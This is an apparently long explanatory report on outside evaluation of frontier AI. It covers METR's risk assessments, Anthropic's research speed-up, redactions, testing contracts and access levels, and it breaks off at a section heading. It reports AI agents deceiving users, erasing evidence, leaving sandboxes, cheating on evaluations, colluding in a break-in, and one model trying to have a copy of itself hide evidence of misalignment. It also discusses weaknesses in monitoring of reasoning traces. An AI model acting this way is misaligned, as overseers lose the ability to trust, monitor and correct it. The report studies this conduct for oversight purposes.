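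To study motive, METR rated incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deceptiveness covers the steps an agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to the user, erasing evidence or discouraging people from looking into a falsehood.

METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or on benchmarks designed to measure propensity. That seems right, because models often recognise alignment tests. But a collection of incidents is also biased, because it contains only behaviour that somebody noticed and reported. METR could not rate actions that an agent successfully hid. The collection is therefore good evidence that agents sometimes deceive people, but not of how often they do.

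The evidence on opportunity depended heavily on how the models worked. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next piece of text, so it has to write out any long argument in which each step builds on the last. METR concluded that this was true of each company's most capable model, based on information about the models' architecture. It also ran the models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, and studied how misleading their written reasoning could be.

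METR had to rely more on the companies' word about how they had trained the models. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. If they had, a monitor might have been reading text that the model had learned to make presentable. METR also drew on an exercise in which one of its researchers tested Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company.

### Starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going

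METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The argument that agents could start a hidden operation rests on their engineering skill, their willingness to break rules and the uneven quality of the monitoring. Motive is the most debatable part. METR knew of no agent that had egregiously tried to gain lasting power in a real setting, so its case rests mainly on agents that misbehaved to finish a task or to appear to have finished it. An agent might start unauthorised copies of itself for the same reason, without any long-term plan. But running a hidden operation is a much bigger step than cheating on a test, and many agents that would cheat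 might never attempt it, so "plausibly" is about the strongest word this evidence supports.

Cheating also makes it harder to estimate what agents can do. METR found that some apparently successful runs on long tasks succeeded only because the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. The agent may have lacked the skill to do the work honestly, so such runs are a reason to lower the estimate of its ability. They also show that it will break rules to get a result, which makes its motives more worrying. Deleting these runs from a benchmark would discard that evidence about motives.

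METR's claim that a rogue deployment would not last is better supported, because it relies mostly on the agents' lack of ability. Weak stealth and poor strategic judgement would hold back an agent whatever its goals. METR considers the result an advance on its earlier assessments, which needed caveats that this one did not. But the agents' lack of ability may be temporary, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

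The Hugging Face incident happened about four months after the assessment period and fits this account in most respects. The agents organised themselves, without permission, to cheat on hard tasks, which is the kind of motive METR had described. They weren't a rogue deployment in the full sense, because OpenAI had authorised the test they were taking.

The incident also exposed a limit to METR's reassurance, because a company that can stop its agents may still fail to do so if nobody realises that it should. METR had considered what would happen once a company was actively investigating or urgently trying to shut something down, but OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue.

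The argument from visible reasoning has also weakened, because UK AISI has since found that newer models solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning. METR had tentatively planned to repeat the exercise around late 2026, but it could not simply reuse its spring conclusion for the models of that time. METR also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

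The pilot gives a better picture of the industry than of any one company. METR tried not to invite comparisons among the four companies, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public being told. The report shows that the quality of monitoring varied, but not which company most needed to improve.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's next large investigation examined only how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and development. Tests of a model can help show whether it can do research tasks, but not whether those abilities make the company progress faster, because staff may use the model badly or its work may have to wait for computing power.

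From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's records and held about 15 interviews with employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed staffing, training compute and AI usage, along with benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic also shared measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

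Brinsa reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. METR still learned from the records when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which a tester outside the company would not know. Release dates can make progress look slower or more sudden than it was, because a company may use a model for a long time before releasing it, or never release it.

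Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The clearest published evidence for this is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates vary considerably with the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
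|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the AECI analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that the result also changes with the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well.

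Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so that an index built from every company's scores underrates its models. METR also considered whether Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration.

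Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise little change in the rate of progress. Including Anthropic's recent internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible, and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9. Several outsiders had expected less, including researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

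The published evidence therefore makes some acceleration likely, but it supports a doubling of speed much less strongly. It also applies mainly to work that a computer or a clear set of rules can score. AP (2026) left out that qualification when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR was uncertain how far the gains extended to less well-defined work, and Anthropic's benchmarks were getting too easy.

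### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company could progress faster for reasons unrelated to its models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help and at twice its earlier pace with it.

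The 80% is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR did not find that AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

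In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra, who had no part in METR's investigation, shows how both this figure and the estimate that the company is progressing only twice as fast could be roughly right.

Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods used. AI speeds up the discovery of better methods, but it doesn't make the supply of chips grow faster. Suppose efficiency used to grow at a rate $m$ and computing power at a rate $c$. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate while overall progress doubles, the new growth rate of efficiency, $m'$, must satisfy

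$$m' + c = 2(m + c), \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{m'}{m} = 2 + \frac{c}{m}$$

If computing power had contributed half as much as better methods, such methods would have to be discovered 2.5 times as fast, or three times as fast if the two had contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$ matter about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times K}$. With $K$ unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much effective labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra allows for this and estimates a labour speed-up of perhaps ten.

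This calculation makes the Slack result less puzzling, but the closeness of 10 and 12 doesn't strongly confirm either figure. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its earlier trial with software developers found that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all.

Public information alone supports a much weaker conclusion. Anthropic stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a personal note from July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the modelling. Even if Kwa is right, a doubling of labour would raise overall progress by only about 20% to 30% on Cotra's assumptions. The published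 code figure could therefore reflect either a modest or a dramatic acceleration, and METR needed the company's internal records to tell which.

### What remains after the redactions

METR could share the main conclusions about risk that it drew from those records, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

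Anthropic's reason is believable, but it creates a problem for any investigation of this subject. The most convincing evidence that AI speeds up research would show in detail where and how it does so. Competitors would value those details, so better evidence is more likely to be left out of the public version.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can examine the published benchmark analysis and see how much the answer varies, but Cotra notes that METR's reasoning about how much of the acceleration is due to AI is redacted. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding has even larger implications, and readers can't examine the analysis behind it either.

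Without a bottleneck, faster research could produce better models, which would speed up research again. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of this process leads to superintelligence within a year. A shortage of good ideas or of computing power for experiments could slow the process long before then. Outsiders trying to judge which outcome is more likely have to rely on METR's verdict on the most important evidence.

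That verdict deserves some trust because METR saw the evidence, kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction was important. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts might therefore have reached a different number from the same records.

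In September, before METR published these results, Cotra argued that outside investigators should aim for "evidence transparency". Readers would still have to trust that an investigator wasn't lying, but they could judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. METR came fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the Hugging Face agents, publishing much of its evidence and describing its methods. Its assessment of Anthropic falls well short, although METR had much more time and a far wider range of records.

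METR also couldn't investigate everything it had planned to, even with inside access. It had intended to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making its models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could tell the public that the check had been planned, but not how Anthropic was spending its computing power.

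## Who decides what is published

A tester's contract with the developer affects what the public learns from outside testing. Most published findings appear in the developer's system card or in the tester's own report. Some findings stay private. Experts in OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns, for example, report to the company, which decides whether to mention what they found.

### Three accounts of GPT-5.6 Sol

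OpenAI, METR and SecureBio each published an account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the three give different impressions of the model.

OpenAI's system card of 9 July 2026 has the broadest coverage. It opens with the six points that OpenAI considers most important. One is that Sol could find software flaws and pieces of an attack, but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. None of the six points mentions that METR had failed to get a usable time horizon because Sol cheated so much.

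METR explains that failure in its post, giving all three conflicting estimates and examples of the cheating. It also discloses that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. But METR instead based its judgement that Sol was not a large advance partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. The post does not list those scores, so readers can't check them.

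SecureBio's report covers biology, which METR's post does not discuss. SecureBio found that Sol refused just 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while OpenAI called the safeguards for this launch its "most robust yet". Both statements could be true. OpenAI was comparing Sol's safeguards, including filters and monitors as well as refusals, with its own earlier ones. SecureBio was comparing Sol's refusals with those of the best models from any developer.

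The outside accounts aren't always harsher than OpenAI's. METR praised the company for monitoring its internal use of the model, for telling METR about the incidents and for not training the model's reasoning traces to look good. A separate report mainly adds the tester's own view of which findings matter.

The tester's view can get lost when the developer writes the summary. OpenAI itself reported Apollo Research's sandbagging results for Sol and UK AISI's results on simulated networks, and it seems to have done so fairly, since it included unflattering results. Still, a developer's summary doesn't show what the tester would have put first. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

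### OpenAI's contracts

When OpenAI invited applications to its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it warned applicants that projects often come with non-disclosure agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. Members could still publish other research.

Organisations that test OpenAI's models also sign non-disclosure agreements. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from some of these contracts. One lets testers use their results in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. By that month, it had approved reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1.

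The contract defines "Confidential Information" to include the outputs of any model that the public can't use on the day the tester wants to publish, along with any work the tester produced by using that model. The definition covers individual versions and snapshots, so an early version of a model could remain confidential after OpenAI had released the finished one. A helpful-only version might never stop being confidential, because OpenAI doesn't release such versions. Testers need helpful-only versions to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, so OpenAI has the most control over some of the most informative results.

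Another, more generous excerpt exempts research based on publicly released models and ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and their wording suggests that they come from different agreements, so a particular tester may have better or worse terms. One excerpt makes the terms of the contract confidential, so a tester bound by it could not have explained these rules publicly if OpenAI hadn't published them.

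METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the draft of its post on Sol for confidential information and would not judge its conclusions about risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

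OpenAI deserves some credit for its restraint, but readers can't tell from published reports how often a developer objects. If a company blocked a report, a non-disclosure agreement could prevent the tester from saying so. A tester who knows that the company must approve a draft may also leave out a contentious claim before anyone asks.

### How METR's terms changed

METR had far less freedom to publish when it started. It explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it did all its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it didn't want people to call that work an audit.

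Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports gave METR a more public role. For the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) read drafts with and without the redactions and commented on what Anthropic chose to redact, though it could not publish the company's answers to its assurance checklist. In its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR judged that publishing five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic without adding much to public understanding.

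Checking redactions isn't enough if a developer leaves important evidence out of the report. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research relied heavily on a separate private document, which contained an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and details of the staff survey and its follow-up. METR drew on the document in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but did not assess whether Anthropic should have made more of it public. Because METR had access to the survey's questions, it could tell readers that the lowest available answer covered any chance below 50%.

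None of the four companies that participated in the *Frontier Risk Report* had the right to approve METR's public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR openly described the concessions that came with this freedom. A company could withdraw for any reason, without the public finding out, until it had approved non-public information for the report. Companies could also redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, partly because it needed good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its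 assessment.

METR's terms did not improve steadily after that. Its post on Sol, which needed OpenAI's approval, came out after the *Frontier Risk Report*. In October 2026 METR published a new approach to risk assessment that gives it the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. Six days later it published a review of Anthropic's work on misalignment under older terms, which gave Anthropic a veto.

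| Work by METR | The company's power over the text | How the company used it, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but could not veto the report | No important redactions beyond any that the report mentions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | No changes to the conclusions or tone |
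| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| Research speed-up at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review, when it had a veto, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, when METR had its strongest publication rights so far. This is probably because METR had much more to reveal in November. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that the October review relied solely on an internal version of Anthropic's risk report. For the November assessment, METR had spent weeks with the company's research records. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness,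 since a company that shows a tester little has little to redact.

### The new terms in practice

Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR on 15 October. Writing for the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The November assessment showed that both descriptions were accurate.

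METR opened that assessment by disclosing the redactions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Describing the redactions was sometimes difficult, because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions, both in the assessment and in its companion review of Anthropic's risk report.

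This is an improvement on a report that doesn't disclose its redactions. Readers know that the published benchmark analysis is only part of METR's case and that they should put less confidence in conclusions they can't check. But METR still decides which redactions are important enough to describe, as it did in the spring, and its right to disclose a redaction doesn't let it reverse one.

Anthropic let METR publish the finding that the company's models had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold, so it does not seem to have used its redactions to hide bad news. Brinsa cites a post in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be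 ideal".

Mowshowitz naturally took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. But METR itself found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous, so it might not settle the matter. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if the report could not have been published otherwise. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could get the evidence to people with the power to act on it while keeping it from competitors.

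### What a usable report contains

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 for this kind of work. SecureBio helped to write it and has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio's reports state which tests it ran, what it found, and which software, tools and settings it used. They also state which versions of the model it had access to and for how long. If that access was too limited to assess something important, SecureBio says so and explains how this affects its judgement of the risk.

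AEF-1 also covers who controls a report's text. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own interpretation. The developer sees the report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but it may not remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, and it publishes corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind.

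These principles are hard to reconcile with the broadest of OpenAI's contract excerpts, under which almost any result from an unreleased model is confidential until OpenAI approves its publication. SecureBio may have negotiated narrower terms. Whatever its terms, it has published findings unfavorable to OpenAI, such as Sol's low refusal rate and the weakness it found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

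STREAM, a 2025 standard for the reports developers write about their own models, initially covers chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, a developer should explain how a test relates to a threat, how the test was built and scored, how the developer drew out the model's best performance, how people did on the same test, and how the results affected the company's decision. Readers can learn little from a score of 54%, for instance, without knowing what experts scored and whether the model refused any questions.

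Such details let readers reach conclusions that the developer didn't draw. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used past conversations to predict how often Sol would break its content rules. It found two significant changes from GPT-5.5. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a significance level of 0.1 and had not corrected for making several comparisons. If it made $k$ independent comparisons and nothing had really changed, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

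$$1 - 0.9^k$$

With ten comparisons, that is about 65%. Either change could therefore easily be noise, and readers couldn't have known that from the percentages alone. OpenAI also admitted it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, because it had since changed its method. These results concern everyday misuse, but the same kind of disclosure would help readers judge a test of biological or cyber capability.

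### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy is justified, because a report that explained exactly how a model had defeated a DNA-screening program could help someone repeat the attack. SecureBio withholds material that is too dangerous for a model to provide by the standards of its BioTIER test, or that experts in universities, civil society and government advise it not to publish.

Testers also have to keep some information from developers. SecureBio keeps part of each question set private and compares models' scores on the private and shared parts, since a large difference could mean that the shared questions had leaked. It gives developers only overall scores so that they can't identify particular questions and improve a model's answers to them. As a result, nobody outside SecureBio can check the grading question by question.

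Commercial secrecy is harder to assess because the company's commercial interest and the public's interest in safety can support the same redaction, and an outsider can't tell which one decided it. If Anthropic's research methods would help competitors build more capable models faster, publishing them would cost the company money and could also increase the danger that METR was investigating. Anthropic wants evaluators to give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions in place of the information it withholds.

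Delayed publication can solve part of the problem. Under the two-year limit in one of OpenAI's contracts, some evidence could be published after it had lost much of its commercial value. That would be far too late to inform a decision about the model, since GPT-6 Astra was released only 13 months after GPT-5. But other researchers could check whether the tester had interpreted the evidence correctly, which would help them decide how much to trust its next conclusions.

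### Evidence before verification

Cotra thinks much of the discussion about outside testing gets the order wrong by assuming that a developer will make a claim about safety and an evaluator will verify it. The science of losing control of AI is too immature for this, and no company has made public claims that cover all the important questions. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. If a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, its training may only have taught the model to do well on them.

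Cotra therefore wants investigators to act more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for many kinds of evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Shared safety standards could come later, once people inside and outside the companies agree on what the current risks are and which precautions work.

Openness would help developers learn from each other. Researchers at rival companies find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information in private, so they study each other's papers, system cards and risk reports. Cotra says these documents rarely contain enough practical detail to copy a method of training or monitoring. Publication would also allow outside scientists to contribute. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so they might favour standards that give more weight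 to safety.

Cotra also argues that publishing the evidence and methods makes careless or lenient work by evaluators easier to spot. If an organisation spends two months inside a company and publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it did a good job. A company could hire a friendly evaluator and get much the same public document as it would from a demanding one.

Cotra accepts that investigators will always have to leave some things out. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in has an appendix on its methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the incident about as well as the investigators could.

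Companies will find it harder to be this open about research speed. Cotra wants them to share their safety work in enough detail for others to repeat it, but Anthropic redacted details of its research because competitors might repeat it. Sharing that much detail could spread faster ways to train agents as well as better ways to monitor them. Companies therefore have a much stronger case for withholding their training methods than for withholding evidence about their monitoring, their incidents and the failures of their safety tests.

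## What testers are given access to

The access a company gives a tester limits what the tester can conclude. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply a tester can examine the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the tester has. More of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, a tester who spends a month with the public product still can't test the model without its filters.

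### From the public product to the model's internals

Testers with no access before release have to use the public product. They can find out what an ordinary customer could get from the model, but if it fails at a dangerous task, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it. Limits on customer use may also prevent them from making enough attempts for a reliable result. Any problems they find will be in a model that is already available to the public, including criminals.

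OpenAI gives its red teamers different versions of a model depending on what it wants to learn. Ahmad and colleagues set out the advantages and drawbacks:

| Version | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early version without safeguards | Shows emerging abilities in time to influence later training | Harder to use and less helpful, so it may not show everything the finished model can do; may need extra technical work to provide |
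| Early version with some safeguards | Tests refusals, and abilities that later training has added | Doesn't show how safe the released product will be |
| Early version with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Also tests some of the system's protections | May lack the enforcement and detection that protect the released product |
| Released product | Tests the full set of protections and tools that users encounter | Problems come to light only after people have started using it |

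An early version without safeguards can be a poor substitute for a helpful-only model because it may not have been trained to follow instructions well, so it can seem less able than it will become. A helpful-only model's failures are more informative, but its successes don't show that the public could get the same help.

Raw reasoning traces, which developers often hide from customers, help testers tell whether a model couldn't do a task, declined to do it, or deliberately did it badly. They become less useful as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

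Testers with "grey-box" access can see part of a model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token. This helps with rare behaviour. If a model answers without reasoning first, the probability that it will write a particular answer, made up of tokens $w_1$ to $w_k$, is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can multiply them to calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Without them, the tester has to ask repeatedly. If the model gives the answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, so testers still need to sample the model's answers to find dangers they didn't think of.

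"White-box" access lets a tester inspect the whole model and retrain it. Retraining could show what someone who stole the model might do with it. OpenAI tried to find this out for gpt-oss by retraining it. Outside testers rarely get this level of access to models that companies keep private. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that even reproducing another tester's result may require a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

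### Documents, records and time on site

Testers can't find out from a model alone whether its developer would notice the model misbehaving. Internal documents can help, as METR's October review of Anthropic's work on misalignment shows. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic's private risk report included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the company's monitors had responded. After reading these, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested, and that two of the ways a model could sabotage safety research were riskier. It still agreed that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

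SecureBio had similar access when it reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and 110 pages of further material, then answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known weapons. It also accepted the company's estimate that the risk for novel weapons was low, with substantial uncertainty.

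Incident records show how agents behave in situations that weren't designed to test their behaviour. But a tester who has only the records can't rerun the events. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR couldn't run the model behind most of the agents, so it couldn't test whether an agent would still attack if it saw different evidence. Anthropic later did this with Mythos 5. METR also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

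Testers working on site can also attack a company's internal safeguards, which they could not do with access to the models alone. METR's three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI both uncovered new vulnerabilities in the companies' systems for monitoring their agents.

### Who receives what

Access varies a great deal between testers, and between one tester's projects:

| Tester | Model access | Information | Time |
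|---|---|---|---|
| Member of OpenAI's red-teaming network | Whichever version OpenAI chooses for the project | Instructions, which may cover known abilities, limitations and safeguards | As little as five hours a year |
| Specialist evaluator, such as SecureBio | Early versions, including helpful-only ones | Depends on the project; can include an unredacted risk report | Eight days to test GPT-5.5; two months to review Anthropic's February report |
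| METR | Unreleased models, sometimes with raw reasoning traces | Unredacted risk reports, incident records and staff interviews; internal tools at Anthropic | From six days on the Hugging Face investigation to about 11 weeks on research speed at Anthropic |
| Government institute, such as UK AISI | Unreleased models, and versions with reduced safeguards | Can include test material, such as the malicious requests OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.5 | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5; several rounds on GPT-5.6's safeguards |

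Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network usually have the least access. That may be enough for their job of noticing surprises, but it isn't enough to conclude that a model is safe. Government testers don't always get better terms than private ones. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, no more time than Apollo Research had.

### How too little access misleads

Testers with limited access can miss dangers. A tester with only the ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra, for example, would have missed most of its ability to write exploits.

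Charnock and colleagues point out that limited access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A tester in a hurry may report a lucky success without rerunning the test, or miss the kind of cheating METR's reviewers found in GPT-5.4's runs. A tester who knows nothing about the training data may mistake a memorized answer for skill.

Outside testers may get anywhere from no time with a model before its release to more than 20 working days. Less than a week is too short for a measurement like METR's time horizon, so the tester has to choose a narrower question or accept a rougher answer. Technical faults can take up some of the time. METR says that unreleased models produce many spurious error messages, and a tester who can quickly reach someone at the company will lose less time to them.

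The computing budget also matters, because agents can do much better with more tokens. Several companies give METR tokens for its evaluations and research. Without them, a small organisation might have to stop a test while the model's performance was still improving.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of tester access. At AL1, the tester can use the model and read its outputs but learns little else about it, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information, and suits a model that is significantly more capable than the last. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a large jump in ability or a release that depends on the test results.

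The European Union's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that involves. The paper matches AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. "Best practice" is an odd label for the lowest level, but it reflects how little access testers commonly receive, which may be much less than they need.

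### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company computers and can use internal tools and systems to roughly the same extent as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. 春夏冬 reports that they can study how the company trains its models and how its safeguards work, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

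Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier receive only what Anthropic considers necessary for a narrow investigation. Those in the middle tier receive more information. METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier, though Anthropic hopes to have several there eventually. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access once it finishes its current review.

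Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and information about its models' architecture even from METR's team. It withholds architectural information because METR also works with other developers, so a leak could be damaging, and because it considers that information usually has little to do with risk. Employees can share it in relevant cases with explicit approval.

Customer data may not matter much to METR's work on loss of control, though it could matter to someone studying misuse. Information about a model's architecture could matter a great deal to METR, which relied on such information in its *Frontier Risk Report* to argue that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work. If Anthropic built a model that could reason at length without writing, METR would need to know. The exception for relevant information should cover this, but it depends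 on Anthropic recognising the relevance and approving the request. METR can at least tell the public what access it received.

### Leaks, theft and staff time

Companies have good reasons to be careful about granting access. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone with a model's token probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture. A tester who studies the safety filters could learn how to get past them, and a malicious one could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally pass ideas between them. Supervising testers takes up employees' time, and a long evaluation can interfere with a release.

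The paper argues that companies can probably manage these problems with methods from other industries. They could let testers run specific analyses through a controlled connection without giving them a copy of the model. They could also give testers temporary accounts, let them read the most sensitive documents on site, and assign one staff member to handle their requests. Secure enclaves, a form of protected computing, could allow deeper analysis without exposing the model's secrets, but they probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

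METR has its own rules for protecting what companies share. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that even confirming that they *don't* have access to something can reveal information. These restrictions presumably make it harder for METR staff outside a project to check its results.

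### METR's security incidents

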